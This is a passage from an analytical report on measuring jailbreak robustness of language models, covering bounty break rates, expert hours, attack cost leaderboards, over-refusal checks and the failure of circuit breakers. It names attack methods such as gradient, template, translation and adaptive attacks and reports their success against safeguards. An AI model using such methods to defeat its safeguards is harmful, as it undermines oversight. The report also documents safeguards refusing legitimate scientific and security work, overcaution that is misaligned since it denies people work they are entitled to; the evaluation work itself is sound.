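The three newer systems together had eight breaks in 993,000 queries, and the same test comparing them with the older design gives a p-value of about 0.045. This is better evidence that the newer generation as a whole is harder to break. However, the combined figure mixes different designs, protected models and payment rules, and choosing to combine groups after seeing the counts makes a chance finding more likely.

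The Poisson intervals probably understate the true uncertainty. Breaks tend to come in clusters, because a participant who finds one weakness often finds others near it. The rate also depends on which breaks a reviewer considers distinct. If a reviewer counted the exchange classifier's two breaks as versions of one strategy, its rate would fall by half.

Queries are an uneven measure of effort, too. If one participant had left a script running and sent the exchange classifier 200,000 useless variations, its rate would have dropped from 0.0088 to 0.0047 breaks per thousand queries without the classifier being any stronger. Also publishing the number of breaks per thousand hours would help reveal such distortions.

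### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. In the best-known comparison, which Davies presented in 2025, they needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. It also says the improvement applies to certain categories of malicious request, and that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

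The times vary widely within a single generation of models. In Davies's example, one model took five hours to break on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other harmful topics. The times vary similarly between companies, with some of the latest models at the time taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to investment in safeguards. In a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a difficult science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak.

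Expert hours are easier to relate to a real threat than a percentage, but they depend on what the experts know when they start. Davies's team broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, so someone else had done most of the searching. For the later model, the seven hours included finding the attack. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore reflects which attacks were already available. This may be reasonable, since criminals can read public attacks too, but the time for a model can drop sharply as soon as someone publishes a method that works on it.

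Luck also affects the result when a team tests each model only once. To estimate roughly how much, suppose a break is equally likely in every minute of testing, however long the testing has already run. If two models are equally strong, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long to break as the first is then 1 ÷ (1 + r). A 42-fold gap, as between 10 minutes and seven hours, would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The tenfold gap between companies would occur 9% of the time, and a threefold gap 25% of the time. Break times are probably less random than this when experts work through a list of ideas. Even so, a single run per model is very weak evidence of a small difference, though it can support a claim about a very large one.

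The average time to break a system is biased downwards if it counts only successful attackers. Suppose three experts attack a system. One breaks it in 10 hours, one in 30, and the third gives up after 100. The two successes average 20 hours, but the experts spent 140 hours in total, or 70 hours per break. Anthropic's average of 27 hours for its older design covers only the four universal jailbreaks and omits the time of participants who found none. For its final system, the person who found the one high-risk break reported 30 hours of work, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. An unusually skilled attacker might expect to need something like 30 hours, and a randomly chosen participant something closer to 1,736.

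The institute's newer figures mostly concern cyberattacks. It reportedly developed a universal cyber jailbreak in six hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model covered in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. These worked on long tasks involving tool use and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before the release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

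These times are close to the seven hours of 2025, but the comparison can't show whether safeguards have stopped improving. The domain is different, and cyber safeguards have to let through much more legitimate work than biological ones. The institute's own methods have also become more sophisticated. To find a trend, the institute would need to run old attacks on new models and new attacks on old models.

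### From computing power to dollars

Security specialists have long described a system's strength by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations that an automated attack uses. Running a model once takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it processes. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations for 250 tokens. The researchers add up the operations for the target, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge, then report the average number used by the time half of the requests have been broken.

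Measuring the computation an attack needs can distinguish attacks with the same success rate. Against one 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, three kinds of attack all succeeded on 100% of requests within ten steps. Filling in templates took 9.2 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, while an attack that uses the model's internal gradients to adjust the prompt took 59.3 trillion.

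The measure also shows that a defence can raise the cost of one attack and leave the cost of another low. Within one family of models, increasing the size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the cost of the gradient attack by 20, but that of the template attack by only 2.8. Extra safety training on another model raised the cost of two attacks but increased the gradient attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could easily misjudge a model's resistance.

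Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks take more resources than they are worth, since perfect robustness is unrealistic. That is sensible, but the attacks in their study needed little compute. Even the gradient attack took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests. The study covers small open models, and counting computing operations leaves out the hours a person spends thinking, which are usually the scarcest resource in a crowdsourced campaign.

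### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues convert the effort into money. Their July 2026 test of four leading models, introduced earlier for its fixed list of attacks, began with 1,500 attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random from more than 100 million possible combinations of known techniques, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 by hand. Testing all of them on every request would have been very expensive, so the team narrowed them down in three stages.

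Each attack was first tested on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least four, it was tested on 24 new ones and again had to succeed on half. Attacks that passed both rounds were then tested on all 72 requests in the domain, where the threshold for a universal jailbreak was three quarters.

To estimate what an attacker would pay for a first universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues imagine someone who owns their toolkit and tries candidate attacks in random order. This person tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and tests the rest on 103 requests, stopping at the first that proves universal. In simplified notation, the expected cost is:

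cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × D

Here c is the average price of an attempt, N is the number of candidates, s is the share of them that survive the first eight requests, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. D corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of the same trick give an attacker fewer real chances than ten separate tricks. It equals 1 if the working attacks are all distinct and grows as they become variations on one idea.

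Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 10% of candidates survive the first test, 20 out of 1,000 would pass both tests, and D is 1.5. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, which costs 35 cents. The attacker works through about 50 candidates to find one that passes both tests, for a total of $17.50. Multiplying by D raises this to about $26.

The main results were:

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
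|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per universal jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | – | – |
| First jailbreak: chemistry | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| First jailbreak: biology | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
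| First jailbreak: radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| First jailbreak: explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| First jailbreak: cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline finding, that the cost varied by more than a hundredfold, compares two different measures. The $58 at the low end is the average amount spent for each universal jailbreak found, while the $14,200 at the high end is a lower bound on the cost of finding a first one. Using the cost of a first jailbreak for every model doesn't change the ranking. On that measure, the strongest models are at least 69 to 139 times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as expensive as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

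The choice of measure matters more within a single model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at an average cost of $24 per jailbreak. But cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken when measured by the cost of the first jailbreak. Near-duplicates may explain part of the reversal, since the average cost counts every variation as a separate jailbreak.

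The $14,200 figure appears in all twelve cases where the team found nothing, including Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any particular defence. A larger test that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure.

The biology safeguards probably held on all four models because developers had put filters in front of the models. When Timm and colleagues sent plain requests without a jailbreak, the services for Grok and Gemini blocked between 81% and 100% of the biology requests before the model produced anything, but none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. Fable 5's service blocked every plain request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked very few plain requests about chemistry, yet the model still resisted the chemistry attacks, so early blocking isn't the only defence that works.

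Developers of weak models can fix individual domains this way. Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, and Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

The prices depend on how the hypothetical attacker behaves. An attacker who skips the eight-request test and runs every candidate on 103 requests would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much against Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues varied this and several other settings, and the order of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single price.

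FAR.AI acknowledges several limits. The prices assume access to its toolkit, so for anyone else they indicate relative difficulty rather than the actual cost of a jailbreak. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct. It also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which cost more to run but work best against the strongest models. The formula does not account for an expert's wages or an account ban.

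The UK institute's work on GPT-5.6 shows how much the missing adaptive attacks could matter. Some of its universal cyber jailbreaks took only hours, and at $500 an hour, ten hours of expert time would cost $5,000, well under $14,200. The results don't conflict, because OpenAI had acted on those attacks before Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol. But "over $14,200" is a lower bound for one search method, and a skilled person might find a cheaper way.

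The same difference in method helps reconcile the leaderboard with the 620 harmful completions the automated study obtained from Fable 5. Only 17 of these came from fixed disguises, in 46,956 attempts, which agrees with FAR.AI's finding that such attacks no longer work reliably on that model. Nearly all the rest came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies, and even the most effective of these succeeded on only 5% of requests. At that rate, an attack would be expected to succeed on about four of the 72 requests in one of FAR.AI's domains, and it would need about 55 to count as universal.

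### What a published figure should state

Criticism of success rates grew during 2026. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two systems' success rates can be compared only if the rates estimate the same quantity and the test measures it accurately for both systems. They liken the problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one. A larger sample would not make that comparison fair.

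Nguyen and colleagues show that a ranking can fail badly when those conditions aren't met. They tested eight attacks on three small open models with three graders. Translating requests into less widely used languages ranked first under a grader that looked only for stock refusal phrases, with a 96% success rate, and last under the language model judge, with 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 selected answers the researchers read from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

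Changing the budget could also reverse a ranking. On one model, an attack that reworded requests led an attack based on fiction by 64% to 32%. When the researchers limited each attack to five answers per request, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. They also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

Xu and colleagues propose a broader set of 14 measures for attacks, defences and judges, including how consistently an attack works and whether it transfers to other models. They report that these measures often contradict conclusions drawn from success rates alone. But more measures give a developer more figures to choose from, so the organiser should name the main one before the test begins.

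Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to tests that claim to measure something. A single working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, whatever its success rate, and a developer can repair it without knowing how common it is. Someone who wants to compare systems needs more information:

- The definition of a success, and the grader's error rates for each system separately.
- What one attempt includes, how many prompts it can contain, and when the attacker stops.
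- Success at several values of k, with results for each request, so that readers can see whether the successes are spread widely or confined to a few requests.
- The result of repeating the plain requests, without a jailbreak, for the same number of tries.
- The raw number of distinct breaks, the queries and hours behind them, and an interval for the rate.
- For times, the attackers' experience and tools, the attacks they already knew, and the hours of those who failed.
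- For costs, whether the figure includes wages and tools, and whether it refers to the first jailbreak or the average one.

A report on a bounty could give most of this information in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "Forty vetted participants, using their own tools, sent 60,000 prompts in 900 hours. They found three distinct strategies that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions, or 0.05 strategies per thousand prompts (95% interval 0.01 to 0.15). The quickest took 22 hours to develop, and 37 participants found none."

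## Checking that the defended model is still useful

A model that refuses every request will survive any jailbreak campaign, but it is useless. Less extreme overblocking is harder to spot. A filter that blocks half of all requests at random halves the attack success rate without detecting anything harmful. A claim that a defence held up therefore means little until someone measures how useful the model still is, with the same classifiers and thresholds that the attackers faced.

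### How to run the check

An organiser can cover most of the ground with five measurements:

1. Run capability benchmarks with the safeguards on and off. Capability retention is the score with safeguards divided by the score without them.
2. Send the model harmless requests that look alarming, along with dangerous ones that it should refuse.
3. Run the safeguards silently on real traffic. They record what they would have blocked while users get their normal answers, and people then read a sample of the flagged requests to see how many were harmless.
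4. Have specialists, such as biologists and security staff, do their own work with the defended model, and report each group's results separately.
5. Measure the added compute and delay, including the delay for the slowest requests.

Outsiders can rarely do the benchmark comparison, because they can't switch off a company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* allows a rough version of it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%, so Fable kept about 92% of Mythos's score. Compared with a model with no safeguards, the share kept is probably lower, because Mythos still has some safeguards and weaker Claude models finished the tasks that Fable's safeguards interrupted.

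Benchmarks contain few requests that sound dangerous, so they should be paired with a set of requests that do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* provides results for 26 models on harmless but sensitive prompts that models tend to refuse, and on toxic prompts that they should refuse. Both kinds are needed because models that refuse dangerous requests at similar rates can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. In *RefusalBench*, a test built on biology research prompts, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates for harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

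*RefusalBench* combines the two rates in a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every request has a J of zero, and so does one that answers every request. Grok 4.20 scores at least 92 points and Kimi K2.6 at most nine. J gives equal weight to missing a dangerous request and blocking a harmless one, which few people would accept for biological weapons. Organisers should therefore publish the refusal rates for dangerous and harmless requests as well as the difference between them.

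A set of single prompts also misses some refusals. The Stanford release detects refusals by looking for stock phrases, so it would overlook an evasive answer or a silent switch to a weaker model. Something other than the prompt may also trigger the safeguards. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 also cover files, search results, memory and connected tools, any of which can cause a switch to a weaker model. Testing with specialists' real projects would catch these cases.

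Most classifiers have an adjustable threshold, and making it stricter catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. In its 2025 work, Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for its two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on over-refusal. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Two defences are much easier to compare if the organiser first sets them to refuse the same share of harmless requests. Otherwise, one may look stronger only because its developer chose a stricter threshold.

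### Averages hide the users who lose most

Suppose biologists send 5,000 of a service's million daily requests, and a classifier blocks 2,000 of theirs and 100 of everyone else's. The classifier blocks only 0.21% of all requests, but the biologists lose 40% of theirs.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when it tested classifiers for chemical weapons on four kinds of harmless or ordinary material:

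| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without them |
| 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat | 3.4%, besides the 3.6% the model itself refused |
| Easier chemistry exam questions | 1.5% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The classifiers blocked graduate chemistry questions at nearly 70 times the rate of ordinary conversations. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers not being capable enough to judge difficult technical text. In support of this, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness. A developer can therefore block fewer specialists' questions by spending more on compute.

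A count of refusals misses safeguards that weaken a model's help without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of such safeguards, which were meant to stop people using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations produced 0.1% of traffic and all the affected requests, the safeguards would affect about 30% of their requests.

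### The prototype that survived was not the one fit to deploy

The classifiers that withstood the first bounty refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because Anthropic had set their thresholds for robustness. The finding that no one produced a universal jailbreak in two months applies to this system, which few customers would have tolerated.

Anthropic then improved the training, partly by giving the classifiers a much fuller description of harmless subjects. The new version, whose rules still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also stopped more of a sample of the bounty's attack prompts than the prototype had. This comparison favours the new version, because red-teamers had written those prompts against the prototype and had no chance to adapt them.

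The best-known figures come from another system, which screened only for chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and protected a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. Part of the improvement on the earlier 44% refusal rate therefore comes from screening for fewer subjects. The public demo, where a team did find a universal jailbreak, also used a revised version of the classifiers.

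An increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations is about 19 extra refusals. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that the increase was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it is zero. Classifiers can only add refusals to those the model already makes, so if Anthropic ran both versions on the same conversations, the classifiers caused the 19 extra refusals and only the exact rate is uncertain.

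The compute figure depends on how people use the service. Anthropic estimated it from token prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges, in which the average prompt had about 19,000 tokens and the average answer about 600. The classifiers read all of this text but write almost nothing. Reading a token costs less than writing one, so the classifiers would account for a smaller share of the total cost on a service with short prompts and long answers.

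Reducing a classifier's false alarms can also strengthen the defence, because the classifier can then use a stricter threshold without exceeding the limit on refusals. In one experiment, Anthropic found that training on the description of harmless subjects improved robustness by more than 40%.

All four systems in Anthropic's 2026 paper refused far less traffic than the prototype. The exchange classifier needed more computing power than the older design, but the last two systems needed much less:

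| System | Compute, older design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic ran a silent trial of the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the slower classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. That 0.05% includes any real attacks, so the share of harmless queries the system would have blocked may be smaller.

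Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to compute and has a refusal rate of 0.05%, an 87% drop from the 0.38% measured for the original system in 2025. But the original design, as rebuilt for the 2026 tests, refused only 0.073%, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The final system uses much less compute than the two-stage system but refuses slightly more often. Anthropic also found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its external classifiers did, so scientists may account for a disproportionate share of the refusals.

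Unlike the 2025 prototype, the final system did well on both robustness and usefulness. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak, and the system would have interfered with very few ordinary users. This is much better evidence of a practical defence than the first bounty, even though red-teamers spent more hours on that one.

### Circuit breakers and what they cost

Circuit breakers change the model itself instead of adding a filter around it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrained models on two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. Training tries to reduce two quantities, where r_old is the original model's internal activity on a piece of text and r_new is the retrained model's:

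loss on harmful text = max(0, cos(r_old, r_new))

loss on harmless text = ‖r_old − r_new‖

The cosine measures how closely the directions of two patterns of activity match. Reducing it to zero on harmful text makes the new activity unrelated to the pattern that used to produce the harmful answer. The loss on harmless text penalises any change in activity on that text, to protect the model's ordinary abilities. Training begins with all the weight on the harmful-text loss and shifts weight to the harmless-text loss until both count equally. If an attacker gets the retrained model to start a harmful answer, the model tends to break off or become incoherent, whichever prompt the attacker used.

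On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions in conversation, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on a group of knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Zou and colleagues therefore claimed that the model lost less than 1% of its capability.

Days after the code came out, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported that the refusal rate on harmless prompts from OR-Bench rose from 4% to 38.5%. This was a much larger increase than Zou and colleagues had found in their own over-refusal test on WildChat, where refusals by the Llama model rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

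Both results can be correct because WildChat consists of ordinary conversations, while OR-Bench concentrates on prompts that sound alarming. A typical user of the retrained model would not be refused in more than a third of conversations, but someone asking about crime, medicine or security might be. The harmless training text already included XSTest, another collection designed to expose exaggerated refusals, but training on it evidently didn't prevent the increase in refusals on OR-Bench.

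Extra refusals don't explain all of the improvement in robustness. Zou and colleagues also built a simple probe that stopped the model when it detected harmful activity, and set its threshold so that the Llama model refused 6.2% of WildChat, the same share as with circuit breakers. Across five test conditions, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against the probe and 3.1% of the time against circuit breakers.

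The circuit breakers paper's strongest robustness claim did not hold up. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) strengthened one of the original paper's own attacks and allowed it 20 answers per request. Its success rate rose from 9.6% to 100% on the Llama model and from 15.7% to 100% on a Mistral model. It was equally successful against three open models without circuit breakers. The attack requires direct access to the model's internals, so they consider it unrealistic against closed commercial models, but they also mention that other testers were finding ordinary prompts that worked.

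The two Gray Swan prototypes that survived the company's 2024 championship used circuit breakers among their defences. The 38.5% figure comes from a published research model, so we can't infer from it how often the prototypes refused harmless requests. But it is a good reason to test those exact prototypes for over-refusal before anyone treats them as practical defences.

### Fable 5's safety margin

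Anthropic explains that it deliberately gave Claude Fable 5 a wide safety margin, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get past the cybersecurity classifiers. The margin also provides some protection against weak jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifiers gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported early data showing that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) repeated the figure and noted that users had previously complained that Anthropic's filters blocked too much.

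The two rates, fewer than 5% of sessions and 0.05% of queries, are hard to compare because one session can contain many requests. If each request had a 0.1% chance of setting off a classifier, about 5% of 50-request sessions would include at least one switch (1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049). A single switch may also have little effect on a long session, or it may ruin the session if it comes at the hardest step.

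*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers found far higher rates in some subjects. Opus 4.8 took over about 8% of the tasks in a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks.

Another firm, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 both with Opus answering the questions it refused and with refusals counted as failures. The overall score was 75.14% with Opus answering and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Vals AI also reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, which a buyer who looked only at the overall score would have missed, along with the GPQA drop.

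Falling back to the weaker Opus 4.8 when Fable 5's safeguards block a task reduces the loss to users but doesn't eliminate it. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that it handled by itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This seven-point gap is a rough estimate of what users lose in a fallback, though the blocked tasks may differ in difficulty. Developers who use Fable 5 through its API get a refusal instead unless they turn the fallback on.

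Security professionals have good reason to object to the block on penetration testing and exploit development, which Anthropic acknowledges are part of their day-to-day work. The company also blocks a large fraction of low-risk work, such as finding software flaws that other models and tools can already find. Attackers can use those instead, so blocking this work may burden defenders more than criminals.

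In June 2026, Anthropic responded to a cybersecurity jailbreak with a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and that the jailbreak had exposed only defensive work that weaker models could also do. Any fix like this calls for a new usefulness check, because it changes the service for people who never tried to attack it.

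Anthropic accepted this loss of usefulness because a wide safety margin let it release the model's other abilities sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument, for biology, where the company blocked almost all queries at launch. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and misuse could be catastrophic. The argument is persuasive for biological weapons, because a single failure could be irreversible and a blocked user still gets an answer from a capable model. It is much weaker for finding ordinary software flaws.

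Anthropic has since narrowed both sets of safeguards. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, which mainly helped people asking everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic says the model still isn't usable for professional biology research, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a weaker model.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show that the classifier makes 60% fewer mistakes. Requests for penetration testing still go to a weaker model. Specialists can apply for verified access to less restricted models, which may suit a large security company better than an independent researcher.

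### Comparing two defences on both axes

In this invented example, two defences protect the same model, and equally skilled groups of red-teamers spend the same effort on each.

| | No safeguards | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | – | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| High-risk breaks | – | 0 | 3 |
| Dangerous requests refused, no jailbreak used | 5% | 99% | 97% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 2% | 45% | 8% |
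| Youden's J | 3 points | 54 points | 89 points |
| Real traffic blocked in a silent trial | – | 3% | 0.1% |
| General benchmark score | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Biologists' own tasks completed | 60% | 12% | 51% |
| Capability retention for biologists | – | 20% | 85% |
| Added compute | – | 20% | 3% |

The evidence that A is more secure than B is weak. All three breaks were on B, but this would happen one time in eight if the two defences were equally strong and breaks occurred independently. A developer who published only the number of breaks would declare A the winner, despite strong evidence that A makes the model less useful than B does. Under A, biologists lose four fifths of what the model could do for them, although the general benchmark score falls by only two points.

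The organiser could learn more by loosening A's thresholds until it also blocks 0.1% of real traffic, then having people attack it again. If A still breaks less often than B, it is the better design. If it now breaks as often, its clean record came mostly from refusing so much.

A developer who must choose before that test is finished should consider how much harm a break could do. If the model could give serious help with a biological weapon, A is defensible as a temporary measure, preferably with a separate version for vetted biologists. If the model's answers add little to what a search engine provides, B is the better choice despite its three breaks.

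## What a period without breaks establishes

In the last example, Defence A had no high-risk breaks in 200,000 queries. That rules out a high break rate, but attackers might still break the system about once in every 67,000 queries. This figure comes from a short calculation that applies to any campaign in which nobody succeeded.

### The rule of three

Suppose again that breaks occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no breaks in n hours is then e^(−λn). To find the 95% upper bound on the rate, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

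e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n breaks per hour, a record of n hours with no breaks would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for attempts or queries as well as hours, provided the units are independent.

| Campaign | Hours without a universal jailbreak (rounded) | Upper bound on the rate | Breaks in 100,000 hours at that rate |
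|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty | 3,000 | one per 1,000 hours | 100 |
| Anthropic's final classifier system | 1,700 | one per 567 hours | 176 |
| Public part of the bounty before Fable 5 | 1,000 | one per 333 hours | 300 |

Ten thousand people who each try for ten hours would put in 100,000 hours, which a popular model could plausibly face after release. The upper limit for that many hours is 176 breaks, and the true number could be zero. One possibility between these extremes is a rate of one break per 2,450 hours. At that rate, 1,700 hours would pass without a break half the time, and 100,000 hours would produce about 41 breaks.

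The final system also had one high-risk break. Having one event instead of none raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, so the bound for high-risk breaks is about one per 360 hours.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's results, which were no universal jailbreaks in the 3,000 hours of its first bounty and one in the roughly 3,700 hours of the public demo. If both systems had broken at an average rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the bounty would have had a 44% chance of producing none. Chance alone could therefore explain the difference, although the systems and rules also differed in several ways.

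The formula uses hours of attack, not calendar time. If a system goes a year without a break but people attack it for only 50 hours, the upper bound on its break rate is one per 17 hours. If it survives 3,700 hours of attacks in a single week, the bound is one per 1,233 hours. "Unbroken for a year" is therefore uninformative without the system's exposure, meaning the total attacking effort it faced.

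Measures of exposure should count only attacks that reached the system. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a small study that used a language model as the attacker, the attacking model refused to take part in three of its ten possible turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's measured resistance therefore came partly from the attacker's refusals.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of breaks, but it doesn't give the probability that a system will hold for another month. Engineers who certify aircraft software have faced a similar problem for decades. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and no one can run a test for anywhere near that long.

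Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what a failure-free test is worth. They used a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (how plausible each failure rate seems before the test) and updates it with the results. To represent an observer who knows nothing useful beforehand, they treated every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then:

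t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability of survival is one half, so a system that has survived 1,700 hours of attack has an even chance of surviving another 1,700. Its chance of surviving another 89 hours is 95%, and its chance of surviving another 100,000 is less than 2%.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, so they also examined observers who start with definite beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer must already give a system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without failures, that the chance is 50%, so the test contributes very little to the conclusion.

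Jailbreak researchers have prior knowledge, most of it discouraging. For example, the record of Anthropic's older classifier design, four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, could serve as the prior for its final system. With this prior, after the final system's 198,000 queries without a universal jailbreak, the chance of none in another 198,000 is 45%, close to the 50% from the vague prior. Over the next ten million queries, the chance is less than 0.01% with this prior and 1.9% with the vague one. The choice of prior makes little difference over a period as long as the test but affects the result greatly over a much longer one. This example is probably unfair to the final system, which Anthropic built after learning how people had broken the older design.

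A developer could argue instead that its methods have worked before. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance of another success as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), assuming no prior knowledge of the method's success rate. After three successes the estimate is 80%, and it applies only if the new system resembles the earlier ones.

Multiplying the miss rates of separate layers doesn't solve the problem either. Two classifiers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if their errors had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every program.

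Anthropic found a milder version of this in its classifiers. Scores from its probe correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This made the probe particularly useful as a second check, but a lower correlation does not amount to independence.

Repairs complicate the calculation because evidence gathered before a repair comes from a slightly different system. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system that engineers repeatedly tested and fixed. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults early, so later fixes remove smaller and smaller risks. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini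 see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the system for a long time afterwards without a failure.

Jailbreaks differ from ordinary software failures because attackers look for them deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users may never encounter such a fault, but an attacker can search for it, so the time it would take to find by accident is irrelevant.

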